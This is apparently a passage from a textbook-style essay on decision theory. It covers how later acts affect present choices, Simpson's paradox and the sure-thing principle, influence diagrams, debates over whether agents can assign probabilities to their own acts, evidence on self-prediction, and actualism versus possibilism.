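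Suppose a woman is deciding between two gyms. Gym a is cheaper and better equipped than gym b, but it is across town, while gym b is next door to her office. After joining, she will either exercise regularly (c) or hardly ever go (d). Her utilities already account for the travel.

| | Utility if she exercises (c) | Utility if she doesn't (d) | Probability of c | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
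| Gym a | 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| Gym b | 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 8.2 |

Gym a is better by 1 whether or not she later exercises. But she is much more likely to exercise if she joins gym b, which is next door, and at either gym exercising is worth 8 more to her than staying away. Her expected utility is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 with gym a and 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 with gym b, so she should join gym b.

Both totals obey the identity for averaging over later acts, and we can use it to split the difference between them into two parts. With x running over the later acts,

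U(a) − U(b) = Σ P(x | a) × [U(a, x) − U(b, x)] + Σ [P(x | a) − P(x | b)] × U(b, x)

The first sum is gym a's advantage with her later behaviour held fixed, which is 1. The second is the effect of the change in her behaviour, (0.2 − 0.9) × 9 + (0.8 − 0.1) × 1 = −5.6. Comparing the gyms given each later act measures only the first sum.

### Simpson's paradox and the sure-thing principle

Statisticians call this kind of reversal *Simpson's paradox*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* traces it to papers by Karl Pearson in 1899 and George Yule in 1903, although it takes its name from a paper that Simpson published in 1951. A common example is a medical treatment. Suppose that 100 patients took a drug and 100 did not:

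| | Men who recovered | Women who recovered | All who recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 20 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 36 of 100 |
| No drug | 81 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 82 of 100 |

Both men and women did better with the drug, but the patients as a whole did worse. The totals are the gym figures multiplied by ten, yet the right decision is the opposite one. Taking the drug doesn't change a patient's sex, so if sex is the only relevant difference between patients who took it and those who didn't, a doctor should prescribe the drug and ignore the totals. The woman should use the totals because her choice of gym changes how likely she is to exercise.

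Savage's *sure-thing principle* relies on the same kind of comparison. He imagined a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Democrat would win the next presidential election, and would also buy it if he knew the Republican would. Savage concluded that the businessman should buy it even though he doesn't know who will win.

In *On Simpson's Paradox and the Sure-Thing Principle* (1972), Colin Blyth argued that the principle doesn't apply when the options involve a sequence of operations. His counterexample is a guessing game, which we can play with the drug records. A player can draw records at random until he finds a patient who took the drug, and then bet a dollar that this patient recovered, or he can do the same with a patient who didn't take it. If he knew he would be betting on a man, he would prefer one who took the drug, and likewise for a woman. But if he doesn't know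 the sex, he should bet on a patient who didn't take the drug, because his chance of winning is then 0.82 instead of 0.36.

In *The Sure-Thing Principle*, Pearl (2016) reports Blyth's recollection that the game at first worried Savage, who later denied it was a counterexample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also argues that such data only appear to refute the principle, while Pearl sides with Blyth. They disagree partly about what counts as an event. In Savage's formal theory, an event is true or false whichever act the agent chooses. Whether "The patient I bet on is a man" is true may depend on which bet the player chooses, so the formal principle doesn't cover it. Savage's informal wording has no such restriction. Later acts raise the same problem, since whether the woman exercises may depend on which gym she joins.

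In Richard Jeffrey's simpler counterexample, the election is for mayor, and buying the property would improve the Democrat's chances. Pearl adds that the businessman thinks the Democrat would be a disaster for the city. He would be glad to buy after the election, whoever had won, but buying beforehand could be a terrible mistake.

Jeffrey therefore restricted the principle to cases where the states are independent of the acts. Pearl thinks this excludes too much, because it would rule out the drug example, where sex and treatment go together although neither causes the other. He requires only that the event would be equally probable if the agent did either act. For later acts, this means that each later act must have the same probability under both present options. The second sum in the formula is then zero, and the first is positive if a is better given every later act. (Whether it matters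 if a present choice merely indicates a later act without influencing it is part of the dispute over acts as evidence.)

The later acts must not overlap either, a condition that Pearl credits to Aumann, Hart and Perry. Suppose a firm will advertise only on television, only in print, or in both, each with probability 1/3. Option a is 3 better than option b if the firm uses both and 2 worse if it uses only one. Given that the firm advertises on television, a is better by 0.5 on average, and the same is true for print. But averaged over all three cases, a is worse by 1/3.

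An option can look better given every later act even when it makes no difference to the outcome. Pearl describes a medical example known as stage migration. Suppose three patients will live another 2, 10 and 20 years, and no treatment can change this. With an old scan, the doctor refers only the first patient to a specialist. With a more sensitive scan, she refers the first two. Nobody lives any longer, but moving the second patient into the referred group raises that group's average from 2 years to 6 and the other group's from 15 to 20.

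The best choice also reverses in the case of the firm's survey. With the launch decision held fixed, the survey only costs money, so an analyst who always held later acts fixed would never pay for information. But a firm that bases its launch decision on the result should buy the survey, because it reduces the probability of launching a bad product from 0.5 to 0.1.

### Conditions for leaving later acts out

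Equal act probabilities are sufficient but not necessary. If the worst result of one option is better than the best result of the other, the first option is better whatever the person does later. Gym a would meet this condition if it were worth more than 9 to the woman even when she stayed away.

A small change in behaviour may also leave the best choice unchanged. Gym a's advantage is 1 and exercising is worth 8, so the woman should still choose gym a if gym b would raise her probability of exercising by less than 1/8. She needs only a rough idea of the difference between the two probabilities. If gym a made her *more* likely to exercise, both sums in the formula would favour it, and she wouldn't need to estimate the difference.

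The tempting argument is also valid for an agent who will certainly choose the best later act and will learn nothing before choosing it. If a is at least as good as b given every later act, a's best result is at least as good as b's. Such an agent would exercise at either gym, and so would compare 10 with 9. If the agent will learn something before the later act, we have to compare the options given each *policy* for responding to that information, and both options must allow the same policies. The survey fails this condition because it gives the firm a new policy, launching only after a favourable verdict.

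With all these conditions, the analyst still has to know something about the later acts. *Separability* can remove even this requirement. Suppose that utility is the sum of two parts, v(a, s) and w(x, t). The first depends on the present option a and the state s, and the second depends on the later act x and some other state t. Suppose also that the present choice does not affect the probabilities of x and t. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so

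U(a) = E[v(a, s) | a] + E[w(x, t) | a]

The second assumption makes the last term the same for every present option, so it cancels when we subtract one option's utility from another's. The ranking therefore depends only on v, and the analyst does not need to estimate w.

The best present choice can depend on the later acts assumed even when utility is a sum of one part for the present choice and another for the later act. The woman's utility is 1 for gym a or 0 for gym b, plus 9 if she exercises or 1 if she doesn't. The ranking still reverses because her choice of gym changes how likely she is to exercise.

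Some problems are separable even though they don't appear to be. An investor's final wealth is her present wealth multiplied by this year's return and then by next year's. If her utility is the logarithm of final wealth, it is the sum of the logarithms of these three quantities. She can therefore choose this year's investments without deciding on next year's, provided this year's choice won't affect next year's returns or how she divides her money then. A charge for switching investments would make this year's best choice depend on next year's.

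### Influence diagrams

In larger problems, it can be hard to see which decisions depend on which. An *influence diagram* shows this more compactly than a tree, because each decision or uncertain quantity appears only once. Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy (2011), in *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams*, trace the method to a 1973 project at the Stanford Research Institute. The project modelled political conflicts in the Persian Gulf to help the Defense Intelligence Agency decide whether to devote more resources to intelligence.

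A rectangle in the diagram is a decision, an oval is a chance event and a diamond is a part of the utility. The arrows have different meanings depending on where they end. An arrow into an oval means that the event's probabilities may depend on the node at the other end, and an arrow into a diamond means that the utility does. An arrow into a rectangle means that the agent will have that information when making the decision. The survey example has six nodes:

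| Node | Type | Arrows into it from |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | Decision | None |
| Quality | Chance | None |
| Verdict | Chance | Buy, Quality |
| Launch | Decision | Buy, Verdict |
| Cost | Utility | Buy |
| Profit | Utility | Launch, Quality |

The verdict has to have a third possible value, "none", for a firm that doesn't buy the survey.

Ordinary influence diagrams assume that the agent remembers everything it has seen and done. Lauritzen and Nilsson (2001) drop this assumption in *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information*. In their limited-memory diagrams, the arrows into a decision show exactly what the agent knows and takes into account. The diagrams can therefore represent forgetful agents, and organisations in which one person doesn't know what another has done.

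### Testing whether one decision relies on another

Koller and Milch (2003), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, introduced a test for *strategic relevance*. They designed it for games with several players, but it also applies to one person's decisions at different times, and *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) uses it this way. A *decision rule* specifies what to do given each thing the agent might know. Decision D relies on decision D′ if changing only the rule for D′ can make an optimal rule for D suboptimal.

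The test uses *active paths*, the routes through the diagram along which one node can be informative about another. A path can run with or against the arrows. It is active if, wherever two of its arrows point into the same node, the agent knows that node or something downstream of it, and the agent knows no other node along the path. For example, the firm's choice of survey reveals nothing about the product on its own, but once the firm knows the verdict, the choice affects what the verdict indicates about the product.

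In the 2001 version of their paper, Koller and Milch (2001) give a procedure that comes to this:

1. Find the utility nodes that lie downstream of D. The decision cannot affect any others.
2. Add a dummy node with an arrow into D′, to stand for the choice of a rule there.
3. Treat D, and everything with an arrow into D, as known. If an active path runs from the dummy node to anything with an arrow into one of those utility nodes, D may rely on D′.

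Let D be Buy and D′ be Launch. Cost and Profit are both downstream of Buy. The dummy node has an arrow into Launch, which has an arrow into Profit, and nothing blocks this path. The best choice at Buy may therefore depend on the launch rule. In this case it does, because the firm should buy the survey if the directors will follow it but not if they will launch regardless of the result.

Now let D be Launch and D′ be Buy. Only Profit lies downstream of Launch, and every path from the dummy node runs through Buy, which the firm already knows when it chooses whether to launch. Launch therefore doesn't rely on Buy. The firm can work out how to respond to each verdict without knowing how it decides whether to buy a survey, so rollback can start with Launch.

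Lauritzen and Nilsson look for a decision with a rule that is best whatever the rules for all the other decisions. They call a decision *extremal* if, once we treat it and everything with an arrow into it as known, no active path connects the utility nodes downstream of it to any other decision or that decision's information. The launch is extremal because the only other decision is the purchase, which the firm already knows. The analyst can find the best launch rule, turn Launch into a chance node that follows this rule, and move on to the purchase. If this procedure works for every decision, the final strategy is the best possible. Zhang (1994), in *A Computational Theory of Decision Networks*, similarly looked for the weakest condition on a diagram under which an analyst can solve its decisions one at a time.

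When looking for the best launch rule, the analyst should give every purchase option a nonzero probability. If he assumed that the firm would never buy the survey, the firm would never receive a verdict, and launching after an unfavourable one would seem to do no harm. Lauritzen and Nilsson point out that two results in an earlier article by Zhang and two colleagues are inaccurate for this reason.

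### When each decision relies on the other

Suppose the firm must buy one of two surveys. The reliable one costs 5 and is correct with probability 0.8, and the cheap one costs 1 and is correct with probability 0.55. The manager who decides on the launch sees the verdict but doesn't know which survey it came from, so we delete the arrow from Buy to Launch. An active path now runs from the dummy node through Buy and Verdict to Quality, and each decision relies on the other.

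| | Always launch | Launch only after a favourable verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap survey | 9 | 8.5 |
| Reliable survey | 5 | 27 |

For problems like this, Lauritzen and Nilsson improve one rule at a time until no single change helps. If they started with the cheap survey and a manager who always launches, their method would stop immediately, because changing either rule alone makes the firm worse off, even though changing both would triple the value.

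They recommend starting with random choices, which can avoid this trap. If the firm is equally likely to have bought either survey, launching after an unfavourable verdict is worth −21.5, so the manager should follow the verdict. The firm should then buy the reliable survey. But this works only if the firm improves the launch rule before the purchase. A manager who launched at random would ignore the verdict, so if the firm began with the purchase, it would choose the cheap survey and end up in the same trap.

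### What the tests guarantee and what they miss

If Koller and Milch's test finds no active path, the best present choice doesn't depend on the rule assumed for the later decision, even if that rule is foolish. This is true for any probabilities and utilities that fit the diagram. Koller and Milch also prove that later decisions that are each irrelevant on their own are irrelevant together.

A positive result is less informative, because the later decision may not matter under the actual probabilities and utilities. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) explains that the test is complete only in the sense that, if it finds an active path, *some* probabilities and utilities on the same diagram would make that decision matter.

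Lauritzen and Nilsson's own example shows how this can happen. A farmer has a pig that may catch a disease. Each month for three months, a vet tests it and may give it an injection that costs 100 Danish kroner. In the fourth month, the farmer sells the pig for 1,000 kroner if it is healthy and 300 if it isn't. He keeps no records, so each decision can depend only on that month's test. All three decisions affect the pig's health at the sale, and the test therefore finds that the first may rely on the others. The table shows the expected profit in kroner if he treats the pig in the third month only after a positive test:

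| | Second month: always treat | Second month: never treat | Second month: treat after a positive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month: always treat | 603 | 655 | 653 |
| First month: never treat | 686 | 724 | 727 |
| First month: treat after a positive test | 674 | 716 | 718 |

Leaving the pig untreated in the first month is best in every column. It is also best if the farmer follows the perverse rule of treating the pig in the second month only after a negative test. So he can decide what to do in the first month before deciding about the second, but he could not have learned this from the diagram alone.

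An agent's memory can also make later acts appear relevant when they are not. *Integer programming on the junction tree polytope for influence diagrams* (2019) proves that a later decision always passes the test for relevance to an earlier one if a chain of arrows runs from the earlier to the later. If the agent will remember its present choice, an arrow runs from that choice to the later decision. Suppose the firm is deciding whether to lease or buy vans for its existing products. That decision has nothing to do with the launch, but the firm will remember it when deciding whether to launch, so the analyst would find that the launch may be relevant to the vans.

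Lauritzen and Nilsson deal with this by first removing arrows for information the agent cannot use. If the firm already has the verdict, knowing what it decided about the vans won't help it predict the profit from launching. Deleting the arrow from the vans to the launch therefore doesn't reduce the best expected utility the firm can achieve. The test then shows that the launch is irrelevant to the vans.

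But people do respond to useless information. In the gym example, the utility of exercising doesn't depend on which gym the woman joined, so an analyst could delete the arrow from her choice of gym to her exercise. He would then find her exercise irrelevant and recommend gym a. This would be good advice if she were equally likely to exercise at either gym, but on her own forecast it would leave her 4.6 worse off. If the analyst wants a result that holds for bad habits as well as good ones, he must keep every arrow through which the present choice might influence the later act.

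## Can an agent give probabilities to its own acts, and how good are they?

The woman choosing between two gyms decided by predicting her own behavior. She thought she would exercise with probability 0.9 if she joined gym b, next door to her office, and 0.2 if she joined gym a, across town. Some philosophers doubt that people can have probabilities for their own acts. In 1977 Wolfgang Spohn called it absurd to assign probabilities to things a person can bring about as he pleases. Isaac Levi gave this view its slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction".

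Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions of the claim that it does. According to the *weak thesis*, an agent choosing among options is never certain that she will take a particular option, or that she won't. According to the *strong thesis*, she gives the options no probabilities at all. Both theses apply only to the options she is choosing among now. Under the strong thesis, the woman would have no probability for joining gym b while she was deciding, but she might still have one for exercising next month, which the acts-as-events model needs.

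### Which probabilities the identity needs

The strong thesis can still affect later acts, because probabilities are connected. Suppose the woman says that, all things considered, she will exercise next month with probability 0.55. Given her other two figures, this commits her to a probability of joining gym b:

P(gym b) = (0.55 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.5

If she can't have a probability for joining gym b, she can't have the 0.55 either. As Rabinowicz points out, the same is true of every event whose probability depends on the present choice. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), thinks this counts against the strong thesis. In one of his examples, he is choosing between pizza and Chinese food tonight and believes that he will make the same choice next Tuesday. Under the strong thesis, he then couldn't have a probability for next Tuesday's dinner.

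But the identity for averaging over later acts weights each later act by its probability *given* a present option and doesn't use these overall probabilities. So the woman needs only the 0.2 and the 0.9, and she can hold both without any opinion about which gym she will join.

If joining gym b has no probability, she can't use the usual definition of conditional probability to condition on joining it, because that definition divides by the probability of joining. Rabinowicz responds by letting an agent's probabilities have gaps, as long as they could be filled in consistently. Hájek would prefer to treat conditional probability as basic, whatever we think about deliberation. He argues that a proposition's probability given itself should be 1, even if the proposition has no probability.

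The acts-as-events model can therefore accept the strong thesis about present options. It faces a problem only if the arguments for the thesis also apply to later acts.

### Do act probabilities do any work?

Spohn's simplest argument is that act probabilities play no part in a choice. The agent works out how good each option is and takes the best one, however likely she was to take it. Gym b's expected utility of 8.2 and gym a's 3.6 come from the utilities and the chances of exercising. The calculation doesn't use the probability of joining gym b, so Spohn leaves it out of his model of the decision. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, agrees. He thinks such a probability would be useless to the agent as she deliberates, though he doesn't think it is incoherent for her to have one.

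Rabinowicz replies that probabilities for one's own acts may be useless without being harmful. Suppose that last week the woman had good evidence about her own habits and put her chance of joining gym b at 0.7. She still has that evidence when she starts to deliberate, so she seems to have no reason to give up the estimate. It might even help her, since she could spend less time on options she is unlikely to take. Hájek adds that people seem to revise such estimates as they deliberate. If someone is weighing two job offers and one university adds $10,000 to the salary, it is natural to think that he has become more likely to take that job. Spohn responds to Rabinowicz that decision theory was never meant to describe the process of deliberation.

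A model of that process shows how an agent could have act probabilities without being guided by them. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, takes it from Brian Skyrms. The agent starts with a probability for each option. At each step she multiplies it by the option's utility and divides by the average utility of all the options, weighted by their current probabilities. If gym b has a utility of 8.2 and gym a 3.6, and the woman starts at 0.5 for each, her probability of joining gym b rises to 0.69, then 0.84, then 0.92, and approaches 1 as she makes up her mind. Her utilities determine how the probabilities change, and stay the same throughout.

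Joyce and Levi are closer than they appear, then. Joyce thinks a deliberating agent can predict her own choice, but he also wrote in 2002 that it is always fallacious to reason from "I am likely to do this" to "I should do this". (He makes room for cases where an agent's likely choice is evidence about what her acts would cause, which belong to the dispute over acts as evidence.)

Spohn's premise is false for later acts, since the woman's choice of gym depended on her probability of exercising. Spohn seems to have come to accept this. Rabinowicz reports that in 1978 Spohn considered extending the strong thesis to future acts, but by 1999 he allowed people to have probabilities for their future acts and ruled them out only for present ones.

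### Bets the agent can win at will

Another of Spohn's arguments starts from the idea that we can measure a person's probabilities by the bets she will accept. If she thinks 70 cents is a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar if it rains, her probability of rain is 0.7. The ratio of the fair price to the prize is her *betting rate*.

Suppose the woman is offered bets on joining gym a, with prices and prizes in units of utility. One bet costs 10 and pays 15. If she takes it and joins gym a, she gains 5, which makes gym a worth 8.6, more than gym b. She should therefore take the bet and join gym a. Another bet costs 4 and pays 6, for a gain of only 2. Gym a would then be worth 5.6, less than gym b, so she should refuse the bet and join gym b. The ratio of price to prize is two thirds in both bets, yet she takes one and refuses the other. Her choice depends only on the size of the gain, so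 she has no betting rate for joining gym a, and Spohn concludes that she has no probability for it.

Rabinowicz finds a gap in this argument. The woman should take the larger bet only if she is confident that she would then join gym a. If her confidence comes from being certain that she will act rationally, she is also certain which option she will take, which contradicts the weak thesis. He therefore constructs a more careful version, in which the offer of the bet makes her more likely to join gym a. Because the offer changes this probability, the bet can't measure it.

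He and Hájek both accept that bets fail to measure an agent's probabilities for its own acts, but they hold that the agent still has such probabilities. Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would lie awake worrying about it, and his confidence would drop. But he still has an opinion when no money is on offer.

The careful version of the argument also applies to later acts. If someone offers the woman a large prize today for exercising next month, she becomes more likely to exercise. So if the argument proves that she has no probability for joining a gym, it also proves that she has none for exercising. Rabinowicz thinks the argument would then prove too much, and considers a way to limit it. Suppose that she will forget the bet as soon as she makes it, and will learn of it only when it pays. The bet then gives her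 no extra reason to exercise, so the price she accepts reveals her probability. This doesn't work for a present option, because she bets and chooses at the same moment and has no time to forget.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, also separate an agent's present choice from her later ones. They start from Frank Ramsey's 1926 proposal to measure belief by choices among gambles. A gamble on the agent's present choice adds a fixed reward to one of her options, so her response reflects what she wants rather than what she believes. Liu and Price see no problem with a gamble on what she will choose on some other occasion. This is too permissive, since a large enough prize would change her later behaviour too, but a small prize, or a bet she has forgotten by then, would avoid the difficulty.

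Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that could, in principle, measure an agent's probability for a present option. The agent agrees to trade a bet on the option at a fixed price without knowing whether she will have to buy or sell it. Suppose the bet pays 100 if she takes the option, and her probability of taking it is 0.7. At a price of 60, buying is worth 10 to her and selling is worth −10. If she judges the arrangement by the worse of the two, she will agree only at a price of 70, where both are worth 0. Because she has no idea whether she will buy or sell, the bet gives her no new reason to take or avoid the option. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely so completely ignorant, and that she would refuse the arrangement under Levi's own rule for choosing under uncertainty.

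This affects the sure-loss argument for consistent conditioning, in which a trader sold the firm a bet that it would launch its product. The launch was a later act, so neither Levi nor the later Spohn would object to the firm's having a probability for it. The argument still works as long as the price of the bet comes from that probability and the trader offers all the transactions together. But it doesn't apply to an agent who refuses to price any bets on its own acts. For such an agent, support for the identity has to come from the algebra and from the bad decisions that conflicting figures can cause even when nobody bets.

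### Can an option be open if its probability is known?

Levi's own argument rests on his view that an option is available to an agent only if she isn't certain that she will reject it. Suppose the woman has a probability for joining gym b and someone offers her a bet on it. She can now join either gym with or without the bet. At any price below the prize, her best option is to join gym b and take the bet. Even if the price equals the prize, she loses nothing by doing so. Her betting rate for joining gym b is therefore 1. If betting rates are probabilities, she is certain to join gym b, and gym a is no longer available to her.

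The same reasoning applies to every choice, so the only available options would be the best ones. The theory that people should choose the best option would then exclude nothing. Levi wants to keep the theory, so he gives up the probabilities that agents assign to their own acts.

Rabinowicz objects that someone can be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them alone. A motorist behind a slow lorry may be glad to change lanes and accelerate, but he won't accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes. Likewise, the woman may be willing to join gym b and bet on it, but unwilling to make the bet by itself while she doubts that she will join. Levi answers that she has no reason for such doubts, since joining and betting together is one of her options, and she can carry it out by choosing it. If she is considering the bet by itself, he says, she is predicting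 which gym she will join rather than deliberating about it, and he doesn't object to such predictions.

Hájek attacks other steps, arguing that a rational person need not be certain that she will act rationally. Even if she is, she may not yet know which option is best, which is why she deliberates. He also questions Levi's idea of availability, since someone who is certain she will order red wine can still order white. This seems the most damaging point, because a theory of choice can imply that the woman shouldn't join gym a as long as she could join it, however sure she is that she won't.

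Levi's argument doesn't apply to later acts, as he acknowledges. He writes that at the first stage of a sequence of choices, an agent doesn't yet regard the second-stage options as available to him. The agent can therefore predict his own later choices just as he predicts other people's. Levi infers that a tree of successive choices is not equivalent to a single choice among complete strategies, contrary to Savage, who reduces a series of decisions to one choice of a policy.

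The philosopher Frederic Schick disagrees about later acts. He extends the weak thesis to them, because a person can agonise over a choice in advance. This would be a bigger problem for rollback than for the acts-as-events model, since rollback treats the best later act as certain. Rabinowicz replies with a two-player game. Ann can stop the game, which gives each player 9, or pass to Bob. If Bob stops, they both get 0. If he passes back, Ann chooses whether they each get 0 or 10. If Ann is sure that Bob will pass, then passing is worth 10r to her, where r is the probability that she will choose 10, so she should pass only if r is above 0.9.

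Schick could allow Ann to set r at 0.99, which is all she needs. But if she could not give her last move any probability, she could not compare passing with stopping, even though the right last move is obvious.

### Today's toast and tomorrow's

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, defend a version of the strong thesis that doesn't depend on bets. They start from the philosopher Richard Moran's work on how people know their own minds. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you answer by considering whether it is raining, not by examining your mind for evidence of a belief. Similarly, if someone asks what you will do while you are still deciding, you normally treat this as a question about what to do, and answer it by considering what there is most reason to do.

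In their example, a landlady at a bed and breakfast asks a guest each morning whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. If he says yes to toast today, he has made a decision, and she can charge him for it. His answer about tomorrow is a forecast, and she can't charge him for getting it wrong. If she asked him to forecast *today's* order while he was still deciding on it, she would in effect be asking him to decide twice.

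Hájek objected that, if the strong thesis is right, a person's probabilities vanish when he starts to deliberate and reappear when he has finished, although he has no new evidence. Liu and Price think that gaps like this are common. A detective may have been 75 per cent sure at breakfast that the butler did it. If she has since found a new clue and is still thinking it over, it would be misleading to say that she is 75 per cent sure. They acknowledge that we could call the old figure her probability. We could also count the guest and his phone as a single agent, and let an app on the phone predict his order while he deliberates. So the dispute about present options is partly about what to call a probability and what to call an agent.

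The debate continues. *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) criticises Hájek for overlooking the most plausible version of the thesis. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) imagines a volunteer with a chip in her brain that lets scientists control her thoughts. They tell her that they will send her for a walk at lunchtime, and she believes them, so she can predict that she will go without having decided to. A decision also gives a person a view of her own future, but one based on reasons for acting and not on evidence of what is likely.

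There is much more agreement about later acts. Levi, Spohn in his later work, Rabinowicz, Hájek, and Liu and Price all allow people to have probabilities for what they will choose later. But these probabilities can be poor forecasts. The guest in the story says every day that he expects to order toast tomorrow, and every morning he doesn't.

### How accurate is self-prediction?

In *Overconfident Prediction of Future Actions and Outcomes by Self and Others* (1990), Robert Vallone, Dale Griffin and colleagues asked university students to predict what they would do over the coming academic year, such as whether they would drop a course, and to say how confident they were in each prediction. The researchers later checked what had happened. On average the students were 82 per cent confident and were right 68 per cent of the time. They were especially overconfident when they predicted that they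 would do something most students did not.

An error of 14 percentage points could easily change a decision. Exercising was worth 8 to the woman at either gym. If she overestimated her probability of exercising by 0.14 more at gym b than at the other gym, she would overvalue gym b by 1.12 relative to the other, enough to reverse a close choice. If she overestimated both probabilities by the same amount, the errors would cancel out.

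In *Self-Predictions Overweight Strength of Current Intentions*, the psychologists Derek Koehler and Connie Poon (2006) argue that these forecasts go wrong because people base them too much on how strongly they intend to do something, and too little on what will make it easy or difficult when the time comes. If that is right, the woman's errors probably won't cancel out. She may feel equally determined at both gyms and give too little weight to the journey across town. She will then overestimate her attendance at gym a by more than at the other gym.

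The best-known market evidence also comes from gyms. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier studied the records of 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members who chose a monthly contract costing more than $70 a month went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid over $17 a visit, although they could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit. They lost an average of about $600 this way over their whole membership.

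These members may still have forecast their attendance correctly. Someone who knows she is lazy might choose a monthly fee on purpose, because each extra visit is then free. But DellaVigna and Malmendier found other signs of overconfidence. Monthly members could cancel at any time and paid more for that freedom, yet they were 17 per cent more likely to stay beyond a year than members who had signed up for a year. In a small survey, people expected to go about 9.5 times a month, more than twice the recorded attendance. The survey covered different people, so this comparison is rough.

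Later experiments asked people to forecast their gym visits and then recorded how often those same people went. *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance* (Dan Acland and Matthew Levy, 2015) found that students greatly overestimated how often they would go. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Mariana Carrera, Heather Royer and colleagues, 2022), a larger experiment with 1,248 gym members, also found that people had mistaken beliefs about their own self-control. Company directors differ from students and gym members because they have colleagues to check their forecasts and may have made the same decision many times before. But directors can also be overconfident, and a firm often has records that would show whether they are.

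### Correcting a stated intention

An analyst who wants an act probability can ask people what they intend to do and then check how often they have carried out similar intentions. If they may or may not form the intention, the calculation is

P(act) = P(intend) × P(act | intend) + P(don't intend) × P(act | don't intend)

The *follow-through rate* is the probability of the act given the intention. If people have already stated the intention, the analyst needs only this rate.

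Suppose the firm's directors say they intend to drop the product if the survey's verdict is unfavourable, and that they are 95 per cent sure they will. They will certainly launch after a favourable verdict. As calculated earlier, the survey branch is worth 27 − 22q, where q is the probability that they launch after an unfavourable verdict. If the analyst accepts the directors' estimate, q is 0.05 and the branch is worth 25.9, compared with 10 for launching at once.

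The analyst then checks the firm's records. On 20 earlier occasions, the directors were just as sure that they would drop a product after bad news, and bad news came. They dropped the product on 4 of those occasions. The follow-through rate is therefore 0.2, which makes q 0.8 and the branch worth 9.4. On this estimate, the firm should not buy the survey.

With only twenty cases, the true rate could be somewhat higher or lower. A simple way to allow for this is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The follow-through rate is then 5/22, or about 0.23, and the branch is worth 27 − 22 × 17/22 = 10, the same as launching at once. The firm can conclude from the records that 25.9 is far too high, but not whether to buy the survey.

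The formula also assumes that the directors launched those 16 products out of stubbornness. If good reviews changed their minds instead, the formula undervalues the branch.

An agent needs a separate follow-through rate for each present option. Suppose the woman's two gyms pool their records and find that 55 per cent of new members exercise regularly. If she used that figure for both gyms, her calculation would leave out the difference in how likely she is to exercise at each, and she would choose gym a. She needs one rate for people who joined a gym next door to their office and another for people who joined one across town.

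People's behavior can also change once they know their past rates. After seeing the records, the directors may resolve to take the next survey seriously, and the analyst can't rule out that they will. But they were just as sure the last 20 times, so they would need some reason to think this time is different.

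## Should a later act be predicted or planned?

The directors who launched 16 out of 20 products after bad news could expect to do the same again and refuse to buy the survey, or they could resolve to follow its verdict this time and buy it. The identity for averaging over later acts holds for any weights on those acts that add up to 1, so it can't be used to choose between these responses. An agent still has to decide whether to go by what it will probably do or by the best plan it could carry out.

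### Professor Procrastinate

In *Oughts, options, and actualism*, Jackson and Pargetter (1986) discuss this problem through the story of Professor Procrastinate, a version of an example the philosopher Holly Smith published in 1978. A student asks the professor to review a paper before he presents it as a job talk. If she accepts and writes the review, he will get an excellent job. If she declines, he will ask someone else, get mediocre comments and end up with a lesser job. If she accepts and never writes it, he will get no job.

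Suppose that these outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0. The professor is able to write the review, but she knows her habits and thinks that she would write it with probability 0.1. Accepting is then worth

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1

so she should decline. Yet the best plan open to her is to accept and write.

According to *actualism*, she ought to decline, because the outcome would be better if she declined than if she accepted. According to *possibilism*, she ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best series of acts she can perform. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) explains, both sides can agree on every fact in the story. They agree that she could write the review and that she wouldn't, but disagree about which of these facts determines what she ought to do. Most of this literature concerns moral obligation and assumes that there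 is a definite fact about what the agent would do. But the same dispute arises if she has only probabilities for what she would do, or if only her own interests are at stake.

The two views also disagree about the woman choosing between two gyms. The best thing she could do is join gym a and exercise there, so a possibilist would say she should join gym a. An actualist would say she should join gym b, because she is much more likely to exercise there.

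### Objections to both sides

Possibilism can require an act that will lead to disaster. Suppose a broken promise would ruin the student's life, so that the worst outcome is worth −1,000 instead of 0. The expected utility of accepting falls to −899, but the best plan still begins with accepting, so a possibilist must say that the professor ought to accept.

Possibilists reply that the professor has two kinds of obligation. Unconditionally, she ought to accept and write the review. Given that she won't write it, she ought to decline. This avoids the disaster, but only because the conditional obligation gives the same advice as actualism. To decide which answer to send, she needs to know what to do given her habits.

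A friend who knew those habits would also advise her to decline. The philosopher Fred Feldman, a possibilist, accepts this but denies that the advice would be true. If a child always does the opposite of what we say, and lives depend on his turning right, we should tell him to turn left, though he ought to turn right. This shows that good advice can be false, but the professor can also ask herself whether she ought to accept, and she has no reason to give herself a false answer.

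Christopher Woodard tests possibilism on a case of self-interest. A man who is afraid of flying can buy a plane ticket, but if he bought it, he wouldn't board the plane. Woodard finds it hard to believe that the fact that he wouldn't board is irrelevant to whether he should buy the ticket. Michael Zimmerman answers that boarding is under the man's control, just as the review is under the professor's, so possibilists can treat the two cases alike. This reply makes possibilism consistent, but the man still wastes his money if he follows its advice and buys the ticket.

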